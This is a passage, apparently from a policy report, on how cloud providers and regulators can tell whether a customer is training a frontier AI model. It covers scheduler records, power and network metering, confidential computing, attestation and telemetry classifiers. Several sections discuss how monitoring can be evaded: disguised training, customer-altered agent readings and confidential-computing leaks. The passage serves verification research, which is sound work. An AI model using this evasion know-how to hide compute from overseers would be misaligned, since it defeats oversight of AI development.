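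The scheduler records which servers belong to which job, information the counters lack. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds, describes how CoreWeave's update software checks the state of Slurm and waits for a server to finish its work before updating it. A provider with access to the scheduler's records does not have to reconstruct jobs from network flows.

Kubernetes also stores a description of each job, including the container image's name and usually the command that starts it. Either can suggest training if the developer uses a well-known training library. Training programs commonly print the step number and the loss as they run, so a log service hosted by the provider may contain the loss, which hardware meters don't record. These logs are the customer's, however, and the provider's contract limits when staff may read them.

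Scheduler records can also be incomplete. CoreWeave warns that if a customer logs in to a server over SSH, a standard remote connection, and starts a program directly, neither Slurm nor Kubernetes tracks it. The chip counters would still register the work, so a provider can look for accelerators that are busy but have no scheduled job.

Before treating such a chip as suspicious, the provider has to rule out its own tests. CoreWeave tests idle servers once an hour by loading all their GPUs for 20 to 30 minutes. If the customer with 20,000 H100s left them idle a fifth of the time, the tests could fill a third to a half of those idle hours and add seven to ten percentage points to average GPU utilization. CoreWeave logs its tests and could subtract them, but an outside analyst with only the utilization figures could not.

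### Virtual machines

Cloud companies that rent out virtual machines for large AI jobs usually give each one whole accelerators. Engineers call this direct assignment, or passthrough, and it works in four steps:

1. The provider's host system gives up its own use of the accelerator, so no ordinary driver on the host communicates with it.
2. The hypervisor maps the chip's control registers and memory into the virtual machine's address space.
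3. A unit in the server's processor restricts the chip to that virtual machine's memory, so that it cannot read another tenant's.
4. The customer's operating system loads the driver and sends work straight to the chip.

When a virtual machine has direct access to a GPU, the GPU runs at close to full speed because the hypervisor doesn't handle each command. But NVML and DCGM both read the GPU's counters through the driver, which runs inside the customer's virtual machine. The provider can see from its hypervisor which customer has the GPU and for how long, but not how busy the matrix units are.

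Heim and colleagues mention the hypervisor as a possible place to measure the computing a node performs. This works for ordinary processors, but the hypervisor cannot read the counters of an accelerator assigned directly to a virtual machine. Some providers split one GPU among several virtual machines, which requires a driver on the host that can report usage, but customers training large models have little reason to want a fraction of a chip.

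The provider needs a program inside the customer's machine to get the counters. Jiang and colleagues describe Microsoft's monitor for Azure, which runs collectors on every compute node. The collectors query the driver and the Linux kernel and send the readings to separate management servers. On a virtual machine with directly assigned GPUs, the collectors have to run alongside the driver inside the virtual machine, so a customer with full control of the machine could remove them.

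Providers can also restrict what their own staff can do. AWS runs its current virtual machines on servers built to its Nitro hardware and software design. It states that nobody can log in to these hosts, read a virtual machine's memory or access data on its encrypted disks. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged and audited commands, none of which gives access to customer data. According to AWS, most commercial hypervisors give administrators full access. In its newer hypervisor, one small component controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor registers and devices, and AWS says it has formally verified the design, meaning checked it by mathematical proof.

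These are AWS's claims about its own system, though the system has had some outside review. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, a repost of AWS's announcement, cites a supporting report by the security firm NCC Group. AWS also wrote the restriction into its service terms, so customers have a contractual promise as well as a technical one.

Because of the restriction, AWS staff cannot investigate a rare fault on the running server and have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware. Likewise, if flow records made AWS suspect an undeclared training run, its staff could ask the customer about it but could not look inside the machine to confirm it.

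AWS can still observe many other signals. Its Nitro Cards handle network and storage traffic independently of the main board, so AWS can count the bytes without accessing the customer's system. The published limits cover logins and content, and do not prevent this kind of metering. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already meter data entering and leaving their clusters, and sometimes bill for it. The management chip can also report the server's power draw, which reflects a single customer's work if their virtual machine fills the server, but only the combined total if several customers share it.

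### Bare metal

Without a hypervisor, the provider has no software on the server while a customer is using it. NVIDIA publishes NCX Infra Controller, an open-source program for companies that rent bare-metal servers to several customers. Its design principles, which show how an operator can work within this limit, include "The machine is untrustworthy" and a rule that all monitoring must use out-of-band methods. The operator imposes no requirements on the operating system, which the customer must patch and configure.

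The provider therefore observes the server mainly through its management chip. The controller blocks the customer from reaching that chip from inside the server or over the network. It also records which customer holds each server, so the provider can link every power reading to a customer.

The provider can also see from the network settings which servers are able to exchange data, even before any traffic flows. The controller divides Ethernet, InfiniBand (the fast network many AI clusters use between servers) and NVLink into separate partitions for each customer. Because these partitions determine which servers can exchange data, they limit the size of a single run, just as separate clusters do.

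The partitions for ordinary traffic sit on a data processing unit, or DPU, a network card with its own processors. CoreWeave describes the DPUs in its servers as fully isolated from the main processor, and uses them for networking, storage and encryption. A DPU can count traffic to storage and the internet even though the customer runs everything else on the server. Gradients usually travel through separate InfiniBand adapters, so the provider has to count that traffic at the switches.

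CoreWeave also lists what it continues to do for customers who use neither its Kubernetes service nor SUNK:

- It updates and configures the firmware of management chips and GPUs at delivery.
- It monitors InfiniBand events, the optical parts that connect the cables, and the layout of the network.
- It records links that drop and reconnect, but takes no automatic action.
- Its staff check the InfiniBand connections by hand every week.

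The list contains no chip counters, job records or program logs, all of which CoreWeave has on its managed platform. The provider may collect some of them anyway, but the list suggests that providers get this detail by running the customer's scheduler and operating system.

A bare-metal customer can agree to share more, for example by installing a monitoring agent such as NVIDIA's. The need for agreement matters because bare metal is common among the largest customers. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI is subtitled "Bare Metal Environment", so at least one frontier developer rents under the arrangement that gives a provider the fewest readings from inside the server.

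### Colocation

A colocation operator usually has no administrative access to the computers in a customer's racks. The customer owns the servers, the management chips and the switches. Heim and colleagues name power consumption and traffic between nodes as signals a provider can measure without privileged software on the server, but a colocation operator normally owns the power supply and not the network between nodes.

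The operator knows how much power the customer ordered and usually meters each circuit for billing. Energy alone can rule out a large training run, because chips can perform only so many operations per joule:

operations ≤ energy used × highest operations per joule

A server with eight H100s can perform at most 7.9 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second and is rated at 10.2 kilowatts, which gives about 7.8 × 10^11 operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10^26 operations take about 36 gigawatt-hours. A server with eight B200s, rated at about 14.3 kilowatts, would need about 22 gigawatt-hours, or 11 if the developer could do all the arithmetic in 8 bits.

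A customer who used 5 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, an average of 2.3 megawatts, therefore could not have reached 10^26 operations on either chip. This limit on operations needs some margin because servers can do more work per joule at lower power settings. Newer chips are also more efficient, so an operator that doesn't know which chips are in the racks has to assume the most efficient ones on sale.

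At large sites, the calculation can't show whether a run of 10^26 operations took place. Giga Energy's 60-megawatt site in Texas could use about 130 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, several times what such a run needs. The tenant there is itself a cloud company, so the operator's meter would measure the combined electricity use of all the tenant's customers.

Cooling readings mostly repeat the power readings, since nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. They can help confirm that a power meter is accurate, but they lag behind it and would smooth out the regular power swings of training steps. A faster meter on the customer's circuits could still record those swings, unless energy storage in the racks removed them.

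Operators also install cross-connects, the cables that link a customer's racks to a telecom carrier or another customer in the building. They know where each cable goes and bill for it, but normally do not handle the traffic on it. Many fast cables between two customers' racks would suggest that the two share a cluster. Because operators control entry and deliveries to the building, they may know roughly how many servers a customer has installed, and perhaps their model.

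### Readings from inside and outside

The number that reaches the provider can be wrong even if the chip's sensors are accurate. When an agent on the customer's machine reports tensor activity, the value passes through the driver, the operating system and the agent before it leaves the server. On bare metal, or in a virtual machine with its own accelerators, the customer administers all three. The customer can stop the agent by accident, for instance while debugging, or alter what it reports.

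A power reading from a locked management chip reaches the provider over a separate network that the customer cannot use. The customer can still influence the reading, but only by changing what the hardware does, which usually uses up computing capacity. All the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested, for example, slowed training. Outside readings are stronger evidence mainly because faking a report from inside the server takes almost no resources.

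This difference affects how far research on classifiers applies to a particular service. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls ordinary programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. They also require that nobody can switch off the counters, change their values or feed invented readings to the monitor. Those assumptions suit a managed platform where the provider runs the operating system. With directly assigned GPUs or bare metal, the customer runs the driver that delivers the counters. This resembles Rahman and Tajdari's harder case, hardware operators, for whom they would require special protections in the hardware. A provider relying on counters from a customer-run system would need similar protections.

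A reading from inside can still be good evidence when it goes against the customer's interest. If the agent reports 90 days of heavy matrix multiplication on 20,000 accelerators, the customer has no obvious reason to have faked it. If the agent reports idle chips, the customer could be honest or could be hiding a run, so the report is weak evidence unless the power readings agree.

Data collected by out-of-band equipment is not always independent of the customer. For example, NVIDIA's controller records the text that each server sends to its serial console, a simple channel for system messages. The operator receives this text through the management chip, and it may include driver faults that help show when a job was interrupted. But the customer's operating system writes the text, so it is no more reliable than that system's other logs. In colocation, the customer administers the management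 chip, so even the chip's power readings are reported by the customer. The operator can get independent power readings from the meter on its own circuit.

### What contracts allow

A provider may have a measurement but not the right to use it to check a customer's training. CoreWeave's contracts differ greatly on whether it has that right.

CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, the standard terms for its cloud platform, allow it to access, read and disclose any information that it reasonably believes necessary to answer a valid government request, investigate violations of the terms, deal with fraud, security and technical problems, or protect public safety.

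Meta negotiated tighter terms in its *Master Services Agreement* with CoreWeave. CoreWeave may monitor how Meta uses the service and compile statistics and metadata from its logging systems. It owns the results and may use them for any internal business purpose, as long as they do not identify Meta or reveal its confidential information. It may not access or share the data Meta stores or creates on the service, except to provide the service or comply with the law.

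On a plain reading, the clause lets CoreWeave use anonymous power and network statistics from Meta's servers to develop a training classifier, but does not let it tell a regulator that Meta trained a particular model. CoreWeave would need a legal basis for that disclosure, such as a court order, a subpoena or a law requiring it, and would have to notify Meta where the law permitted. A reporting law would therefore help regulators much more than better sensors would.

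Law Insider's *Common use of Aggregate Statistics Clause in Contracts*, from a library of contract clauses, reproduces wording that goes further and appears in three other CoreWeave agreements with unnamed customers. CoreWeave may collect statistics only about its own performance, such as uptime, error rates, capacity utilization and security events, and the statistics must not be enough to reveal the customer's data or confidential information. Capacity utilization might include a count of busy accelerators, but a detailed analysis of traffic or power patterns would be harder to justify, particularly if it could reveal the size of an unreleased model.

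Heim and colleagues argued that providers would have to explain clearly in their terms how they collect and use such metadata, but that they probably wouldn't have to change their existing policies significantly. That seems right for customers on standard terms but optimistic for the largest customers, which have the bargaining power to restrict monitoring and are the most likely to train a model above a legal threshold.

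### Signals by arrangement

In the table below, "default" means that the provider's equipment or software can produce the reading without the customer's help. The provider may not keep the reading, or its contract may restrict how it is used. The entries are based on who controls each layer. Practice will vary, especially in colocation, where contracts differ in how much equipment the operator supplies.

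| Signal | Managed platform | Virtual machine with whole accelerators | Bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order size and rental hours | Default | Default | Default | Space and power only |
| Job records | Default for jobs sent through the provider's scheduler | With agreement | With agreement | With agreement |
| Program logs | Held by the provider if the customer uses its log service, with limits on reading them | With agreement | With agreement | With agreement |
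| Chip counters | Default | With agreement | With agreement | With agreement |
| Management-chip readings | Default | Default, for the whole server | Default | With agreement |
| Traffic between servers | Default | Default | Default | With agreement |
| Storage and internet traffic | Default | Default | Default | Usually only the location of cables |
| Power at the rack or circuit | Default | Default | Default | Default |
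| Code, data and model weights | Contract limits access | Not available on AWS's Nitro servers | Not available without the customer | Not available without the customer |

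## What stays visible under confidential computing

On many cloud services, the hypervisor could read a virtual machine's memory, even if the provider promises not to look. Confidential computing prevents this. The server's processor and GPUs protect the customer's work while it runs, and they produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware and software in use. NVIDIA released the technology first for single H100s and later for servers with eight GPUs.

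Confidential computing only partly limits a provider's ability to recognize a large training run, because the most useful signals come from equipment outside the protected area.

### From boot to the first calculation

A confidential virtual machine needs a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP technology, which encrypts the machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never holds. NVIDIA's GPUs extend this protection to their own memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's account of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed many of the details that NVIDIA does not publish, working at IBM Research and Ohio State University with an H100. Together they describe this sequence:

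1. The provider switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU then runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and a firewall blocks the host from most of its control registers and from the memory that holds customer data.
2. The hypervisor starts the confidential virtual machine and assigns the GPU to it.
3. NVIDIA's driver, inside the virtual machine, and the GPU agree on a shared secret without sending it over the connection. From this secret they derive session keys for each type of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
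4. Software in the virtual machine requests an attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key that depends on a secret fused into the chip at manufacture. The software checks a chain of five certificates leading to NVIDIA, then compares the report's measurements of firmware and settings with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. If everything matches, the customer marks the GPU as ready, and programs can run on it. Customers can hold back secrets, such as the key to their encrypted weights, until this point.
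6. During the job, the virtual machine encrypts data and places it in an area of shared memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data, checks it for tampering and decrypts it in protected memory. Results return the same way.
7. When the job ends, the GPU deletes the keys and wipes its memory.

The GPU still computes on unencrypted data. A firewall protects its memory, but NVIDIA does not claim to stop an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the memory inside.

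### What staff can no longer read

Confidential computing encrypts the code, training data, prompts, answers and weights that the hypervisor could otherwise read. This also blocks the memory scans that some providers use to find cryptocurrency-mining software on virtual machines. The provider can still cut the power or disconnect the network, because confidential computing does not guarantee that a job will keep running.

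How much monitoring the provider loses depends on the service. A provider that rents out virtual machines with whole GPUs loses little, because it already needed the customer's agreement to read the chip counters. The provider of a managed platform loses more, because its monitoring agent would have to run inside the protected machine. The customer could allow the agent, and attestation would show which version was installed.

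### Counters and registers

In full confidential mode, NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters because someone could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A development mode called CC-DevTools keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, and the attestation report shows when a customer is using it. A provider and customer who agreed to a short inspection with a kernel profiler would probably need this mode.

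NVIDIA's white paper does not list the disabled counters. Tensor activity is probably among them, since on some chips DCGM uses the same hardware counters as the developer tools. Some basic readings are still available: *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports utilization and power for B200s in confidential mode. A provider would still need the customer's cooperation to collect these from the driver.

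The management chip also gives less detail. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the GPUs block every path to tenant data and reduce the remaining access to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". They do not say whether this includes each GPU's power draw, but the power supplies can still report the server's total power draw.

Without tensor activity data, the provider can only set a looser limit on the customer's computation. For the customer with 20,000 H100s over 90 days, that limit would again be 1.5 × 10^26 operations, above the US threshold of 10^26, unless the provider could use the energy meter. The customer's 2,500 servers could use about 55 gigawatt-hours in 90 days at their rated power, and 10^26 operations take about 36. An average draw below 65% of rated power would therefore suggest that the customer stayed under the threshold, though the provider should leave a margin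 for chips running at more efficient settings. A lightly used cluster would pass this test, but one running a busy chatbot probably would not.

Gu and colleagues scanned all 16 megabytes of an H100's control registers from the host, with confidential mode off and then on, to test how much the host could still read directly.

| Result of reading a register field | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
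|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

NVIDIA does not publish what most of these registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the 1,042 fields would help classify a workload.

Gu and colleagues also found small leaks in the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. The driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the headers readable, so a host can count commands and sometimes guess their type. Transfers of 4,096 bytes through that processor took noticeably longer than transfers of 256 bytes or less. Instructions to wipe freed memory were signed but not encrypted. The most important route carries datasets, weights and calculations, but its software is closed and they could not establish how well it is protected.

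These leaks would be a poor basis for detecting training. Most reveal how the GPU is managed, not the arithmetic it performs. Gu and colleagues reported them to NVIDIA, which could close them in an update. A provider that relied on them would also be exploiting a security flaw against its own customer.

### Signals outside the protected area

The table compares an ordinary virtual machine with a confidential one. Some entries are inferences from who controls each piece of equipment.

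| Signal | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine type, number and hours | Provider has the record | Unchanged |
| Contents of memory | Readable on many services | Encrypted or blocked |
| Basic chip readings | With the customer's agreement | With the customer's agreement |
| Performance counters | With the customer's agreement | Disabled, except in development mode |
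| GPU readings from the management chip | Often power and temperature | Health information only |
| Traffic between servers | Endpoints, size and timing | Unchanged |
| Storage traffic | Volume and timing | Unchanged |
| Power and heat of servers and racks | Measurable | Measurable |

Network cards and disks are outside the protected area, so customers normally encrypt data before sending it there. Encryption hides the content but adds few bytes, and switches still need an address to deliver each packet. Flow records would therefore still show which servers exchange data, how much and when. The Huawei Cloud method for finding training jobs uses only this kind of information. A 1,295 GB checkpoint also stays about the same size when encrypted, and the servers still write checkpoints at regular intervals.

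Confidential mode can change a GPU's power draw. In one of Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, a GPU drew 728 watts with confidential mode off and 712 with it on. In another, the serving software handled the encrypted transfers badly, and power fell from 687 watts to 543 because the GPU kept waiting. A detector that compares a customer's power draw with recordings of ordinary inference could mistake this change for a different workload, so a provider would need reference recordings made in confidential mode.

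### The H100 generation and its successors

NVIDIA's GPUs support three main arrangements.

| Arrangement | GPUs per virtual machine | NVLink traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, single GPU | 1 | None |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe | All 8 in the server | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted |

In the single-GPU arrangement, one server can now host several confidential virtual machines, according to NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*. Protected PCIe gives all eight GPUs to one virtual machine and encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the processor. It leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for performance reasons, so someone who could tap those links might read it. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts that traffic too.

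Blackwell also gives the provider a small piece of information about each customer, namely which GPUs inside a server can exchange data. The provider knows this because software on its host sets up the GPU groups. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found that the switches in an eight-GPU B300 server allow groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Customers can verify their own GPUs but not the host software or the routes it has programmed.

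Processors and GPUs may eventually exchange data directly over an encrypted link, without bounce buffers. NVIDIA's white paper describes this as a Blackwell capability, but Gu and colleagues note that both GPU generations still used the buffers as of driver version 590. Linux gained initial support for the direct method in February 2026. Removing the buffers would probably remove some of the timing information that a host can observe today.

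### The cost in speed

Matrix multiplication runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed on a B300. Delays come from moving data, and they depend heavily on the software.

| Test | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 B200s | 10–13% |
| Inference, well configured (Asad and Grunseid) | 1 to 8 B200s | Under 1% to about 3% |
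| Inference, poorly configured (Asad and Grunseid) | B200s | 30–40% |
| Inference, mostly default settings (Yin and Wang) | 1 B300 | 13–27% |
| Inference, tuned software (NVIDIA) | B300 server | 1.0–7.5% |

The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. All three groups have a commercial interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang work for Phala. Both companies build confidential computing services. Yin and Wang warn that their main figures come from single runs during a limited period of access to the hardware.

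Inference slows down because the processor and GPU constantly exchange small messages, and confidential computing adds a fixed delay to each one. On B200s, starting one small program on the GPU took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Developers can avoid much of this delay by bundling hundreds of programs into one submission. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single scheduling option. Faster chips lose a larger share of their speed because the calculation gets shorter while the delay stays the same. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower Blackwell card and about 26% on the B300.

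Training slows down mainly because the traffic between GPUs has to be encrypted. On four B200s, encryption slowed an all-reduce from 185 to 156 GB per second. Bundling does not help here, since every byte must still be encrypted.

If training speed fell by 10–13%, a 90-day run would take 100 to 103 days. A provider watching the power meter would see the rate drop from one training step per second to about 0.9, still well within the range of the tracker built by Kimpson and colleagues. Longer exchanges between GPUs would also lengthen the low-power part of each step, though the encryption work might make the dips shallower.

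### Whether a frontier run could use it

The largest confidential computing setup in NVIDIA's documentation has eight GPUs in one server. At the 34% utilization assumed earlier, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations would need about 4,750 H100 servers or 2,125 B200 servers. Each server would have at least one confidential virtual machine, and all of them would exchange encrypted data at every step.

Neither Asad and Grunseid nor Yin and Wang tested training across servers, but Asad and Grunseid say that moving data between servers is structurally harder in confidential mode. In ordinary clusters, GPUs usually send gradients straight to the network card. If the gradients had to go through the bounce buffers, the transfer would be much slower. Yin and Wang measured only about 10 GB per second between a confidential H200 and its processor. At that speed, the all-reduce in the earlier example of a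 70-billion-weight model would take over 0.8 seconds instead of 0.17, or about 8% of a ten-second step. The slowdown would be greater for models that exchange more data between servers. It is large, but a developer who badly wanted secrecy might accept it.

Commercial offerings are smaller. Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud have both sold confidential virtual machines with a single H100. NVIDIA announced general availability of its eight-GPU H100 mode and listed Azure's hypervisor and the open-source KVM as compatible. A cloud could therefore offer the mode, but this doesn't establish that any cloud sells it in large clusters. The GPU modes also depend on confidential virtual machines, while CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI covers bare metal.

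A confidential frontier training run in a public cloud looks unlikely for now, though a large customer might negotiate a custom cluster. Confidential inference is much easier because many large models fit on a single server. A provider is more likely to see a customer who claims to be running a chatbot on thousands of confidential servers. Flow records would be the best way to check that claim.

### Attestation as proof to the provider

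Attestation was designed to reassure customers about the provider's machines, but a customer could also use it to prove something to the provider. To show that a job is inference, for example, they could proceed as follows:

1. The customer and provider agree on a serving program that has no way to change a model's weights or load other programs. An auditor checks it, and they record its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
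2. The customer starts confidential virtual machines that contain exactly this program.
3. The processor signs a measurement of the software that it loaded, and each GPU signs its own report.
4. The provider compares the measurements with the agreed hash. It learns which program is running but not the prompts, answers or weights.

Attestation normally happens once, at startup. The provider can see through its hypervisor when a virtual machine restarts, so it could ask for a new attestation report each time.

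The customer would not have to attest every machine. Suppose the customer with 20,000 H100s proves that 16,000 of them ran only the serving program for all 90 days. At full speed, the other 4,000 could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or about twice that in 8-bit. Both figures are below the US threshold of 10^26, so the provider could rule out a run above that threshold on its hardware without knowing what the other 4,000 did.

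Proving the number of operations is harder. The counters that would measure them are probably off in confidential mode, and a standard attestation report describes the system's identity and configuration, not how much work it has done. A program could instead calculate its operation count from the sizes of the matrices it multiplies and sign the total. The provider would have to trust that program and would need a separate way to account for any machine not running it.

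*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses building hardware that could privately report how much computing a run used, and encrypted links that could show which accelerators worked together. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop and presents these ideas as open research problems. The designs would have to resist physical tampering, possibly by governments, without revealing trade secrets, and work with many kinds of chips and networks.

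| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| This is a genuine NVIDIA GPU with approved firmware | Available |
| This virtual machine started with this software | Available |
| These GPUs in one server are in confidential mode | Available, but the customer cannot verify the switch settings |
| This job is inference | Possible in principle with an agreed program |
| This run used at most a stated number of operations | Proposed |
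| Only these accelerators worked on this run | Proposed |

Such proofs would be most reliable in a rented data center, where the customer has no physical access to the machines. A developer that owns its data center controls the hardware as well as the software, so a regulator would have to consider whether it could have tampered with the chips that signed the report. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's and AMD's protections, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantees.

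## How accurately telemetry classifiers identify training

Few customers have reason to prove what they are running, so a provider will usually have to infer it from readings it already collects. A classifier can automate this by learning from labeled examples to distinguish training from other work by patterns in the readings. Rahman and Tajdari built one that uses nine basic NVML counters. It labeled 98.2% of their test data correctly, but their workloads were short laboratory runs on at most eight accelerators.

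### How a classifier is built

Rahman and Tajdari built theirs in five steps:

1. They ran workloads whose type they knew and recorded the nine counters once a second.
2. They cut each recording into 30-second windows. A new window began every 15 seconds, so neighboring windows overlapped by half.
3. For each window, they calculated 166 features, which are numbers that summarize the readings.
4. They fitted a classifier to the features and labels from four-fifths of the runs.
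5. They tested it on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups until every run had been in the test once.

Neighboring windows share half their readings, so fitting a classifier to one and testing it on the other would partly test it on data it was fitted to. Rahman and Tajdari avoided this by keeping all the windows from one run together. Two runs of the same program could still be split between the fitting and test data, so they also left out whole workloads, one at a time. A classifier fitted to the other undisguised workloads averaged 97.6% accuracy on the one left out.

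Most of the features are simple. Each counter has 13 statistics, such as its mean, its minimum and its standard deviation divided by its mean, which makes 117 features. Another 15 measure whether utilization, power or memory use repeats itself, using the autocorrelation

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − m)(xₜ₊ₖ − m) / Σ (xₜ − m)²

where xₜ is the reading at second t, m is the window's mean, and k is a delay of 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds. Suppose a training job takes ten seconds per step and its power dips for the last two seconds of each step. Readings ten seconds apart match, so r(10) is positive. Readings five seconds apart pair each dip with high power, so r(5) is negative. The remaining 34 features include the share of time the chip was idle, the ratio of power to utilization, and how quickly memory use levels off at the start of a job.

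Telemetry sampled once a second cannot show a cycle shorter than two seconds. The classifier therefore misses the individual steps of a job that runs one step per second and must rely on slower patterns and the general level of each counter.

Rahman and Tajdari got their best results from a random forest. A decision tree sorts windows with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. A random forest builds many such trees (here 400), each from a different random sample of the data, and averages their answers to estimate the probability that the window came from training. Trees can use combinations of features, which seems to matter a lot. Logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, reached 89.8%.

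The classifier outputs a probability, so whoever runs it can choose how high that probability must be before a window counts as training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a provider to set a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

They describe a version for practical use that has two random forests. The first uses all the features to separate AI work from everything else. If the work is AI, the second classifies it as training or inference, ignoring the absolute levels of power, memory use and clock speed. Those levels depend on the chip and the model, so a forest that relied on them might work only on the chips and models in its training data.

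### An early test on a university cluster

Researchers classified workloads from telemetry before anyone tried it for regulation. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) provided labeled monitoring records from a research cluster at MIT. Classifiers using this data distinguished ten model architectures with about 95% accuracy.

That result is hard to apply to a commercial cloud, because distinguishing model designs is a different task from distinguishing training from inference, and a research cluster's jobs differ from those of paying customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues still treated classifiers as something to develop, and warned that the signatures of training would shift as model designs changed. In the same year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called it "likely difficult" to classify chip activity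 from non-invasive measures such as power if a government was trying to hide that activity. It considered the task more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could collect correctly labeled examples from the same machines.

### The 2026 results

Rahman and Tajdari's data covers 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200.

| Type of workload | Runs | Examples |
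|---|---|---|
| Undisguised training | 446 | Image and text models, fine-tuning, models with up to 70 billion weights split across several GPUs |
| Disguised training | 421 | 20 families of disguise |
| Inference | 352 | Mostly language models, including DeepSeek's largest, plus image and speech models |
| Other work | 185 | Scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, idle chips |

The runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted under three minutes. Some counts in this workshop paper disagree. For example, the text gives 162 distinct workloads, but the categories in the table add up to 149.

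| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows labeled correctly | 98.2% |
| Precision | Share of windows labeled training that really were training | 97.4% |
| Recall | Share of training windows labeled training | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows labeled training | 3.06% |

These four figures are consistent only if slightly more than half of the test windows came from training. Precision depends on that share, so the same classifier would be less precise for a provider whose customers mostly run other workloads, because wrongly flagging 3% of thousands of non-training jobs produces many false alarms.

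The results cover almost all the runs, including the disguised ones, and contain false positives. On new runs of undisguised workloads, however, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy. Disguises do not directly explain the difference, because false positives come only from innocent workloads, which were not disguised. A likely explanation is that fitting the classifier to disguised training made it more likely to flag ordinary inference. If so, a provider that prepares for disguises will have more false alarms, but Rahman and Tajdari do not test this.

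Longer observation windows improve accuracy only slightly, from 98.15% with 5-second windows to between 98.2% and 99.0% with windows of 15 seconds to two minutes. A 90-day job contains over half a million 15-second windows, so a majority vote would remove nearly all mistakes if they were random. But the flat results suggest that some workloads resemble the wrong category for as long as they run, in which case voting would repeat the mistake.

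Short windows make the data easier to store. NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring agent reports once a minute by default, which is too infrequent for calculating these features. But a provider could record one 30-second window from each accelerator at a random moment each hour. For 20,000 accelerators over 90 days, that is about 12 billion values, half as many as in the once-a-minute log.

A classifier can also tighten a compute estimate. Suppose it labels 30% of the windows from the customer with 20,000 H100s as training. If s is the true share, the error rates above give

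0.30 = 0.989 × s + 0.0306 × (1 − s)

so s is about 0.28. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the training could have used about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, below the US threshold of 10^26, while the billing records alone allowed 1.5 × 10^26. This is an estimate and not a firm limit, because the error rates come from laboratory workloads and the customer's own mix could produce quite different ones.

### Unfamiliar hardware

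Providers buy new chips every year or two, so a classifier that worked only on the chip models it was trained on would soon be out of date. Rahman and Tajdari tested for this problem by training a classifier without any data from one GPU model, then using it to classify workloads on that model.

| Data used to fit the classifier | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight other GPU models | The ninth | 100% for eight of the nine, over 99% for the B200 |
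| The same GPU model only | New workloads on that model | 95.1–100% |
| One data center GPU | Another data center GPU | Above 90% |
| One consumer GPU | A data center GPU | Often below 50% |

Data from many other chips worked better than a smaller amount of data from the target chip. A provider adding a new NVIDIA chip could therefore probably start with its existing classifier and add examples later.

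The near-perfect scores appear to cover only undisguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari ran many of the same workloads on several GPUs, so their tests on a new chip used mostly familiar programs. New chips often arrive with new kinds of models and training software, which would make the test harder.

### Work per token

Rahman and Tajdari give a physical reason to expect training to remain detectable. If x is the input to a layer and W its weights, the forward pass calculates

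y = W × x

The backward pass starts from g, the gradient of the loss with respect to y, and needs two products of about the same size:

gradient for the weights = g × xᵀ
gradient for the layer before = Wᵀ × g

Training therefore takes three multiplications where inference takes one, or roughly three times the work per token. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that training also uses three times the energy per token, and that a developer can change when this energy is used but cannot avoid using it without giving up the weight updates.

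The argument is sound about operations but weaker about energy. During text generation, the chip draws power even while it waits for memory, so a generated token can use more than a third of the energy of a training token. The provider also does not know how many tokens a customer processed, and a chip drawing 600 watts could be training on tokens at some rate or reading prompts about three times as fast. The two-forest version ignores absolute power levels when it separates training from inference, so it cannot be using total energy to make that decision.

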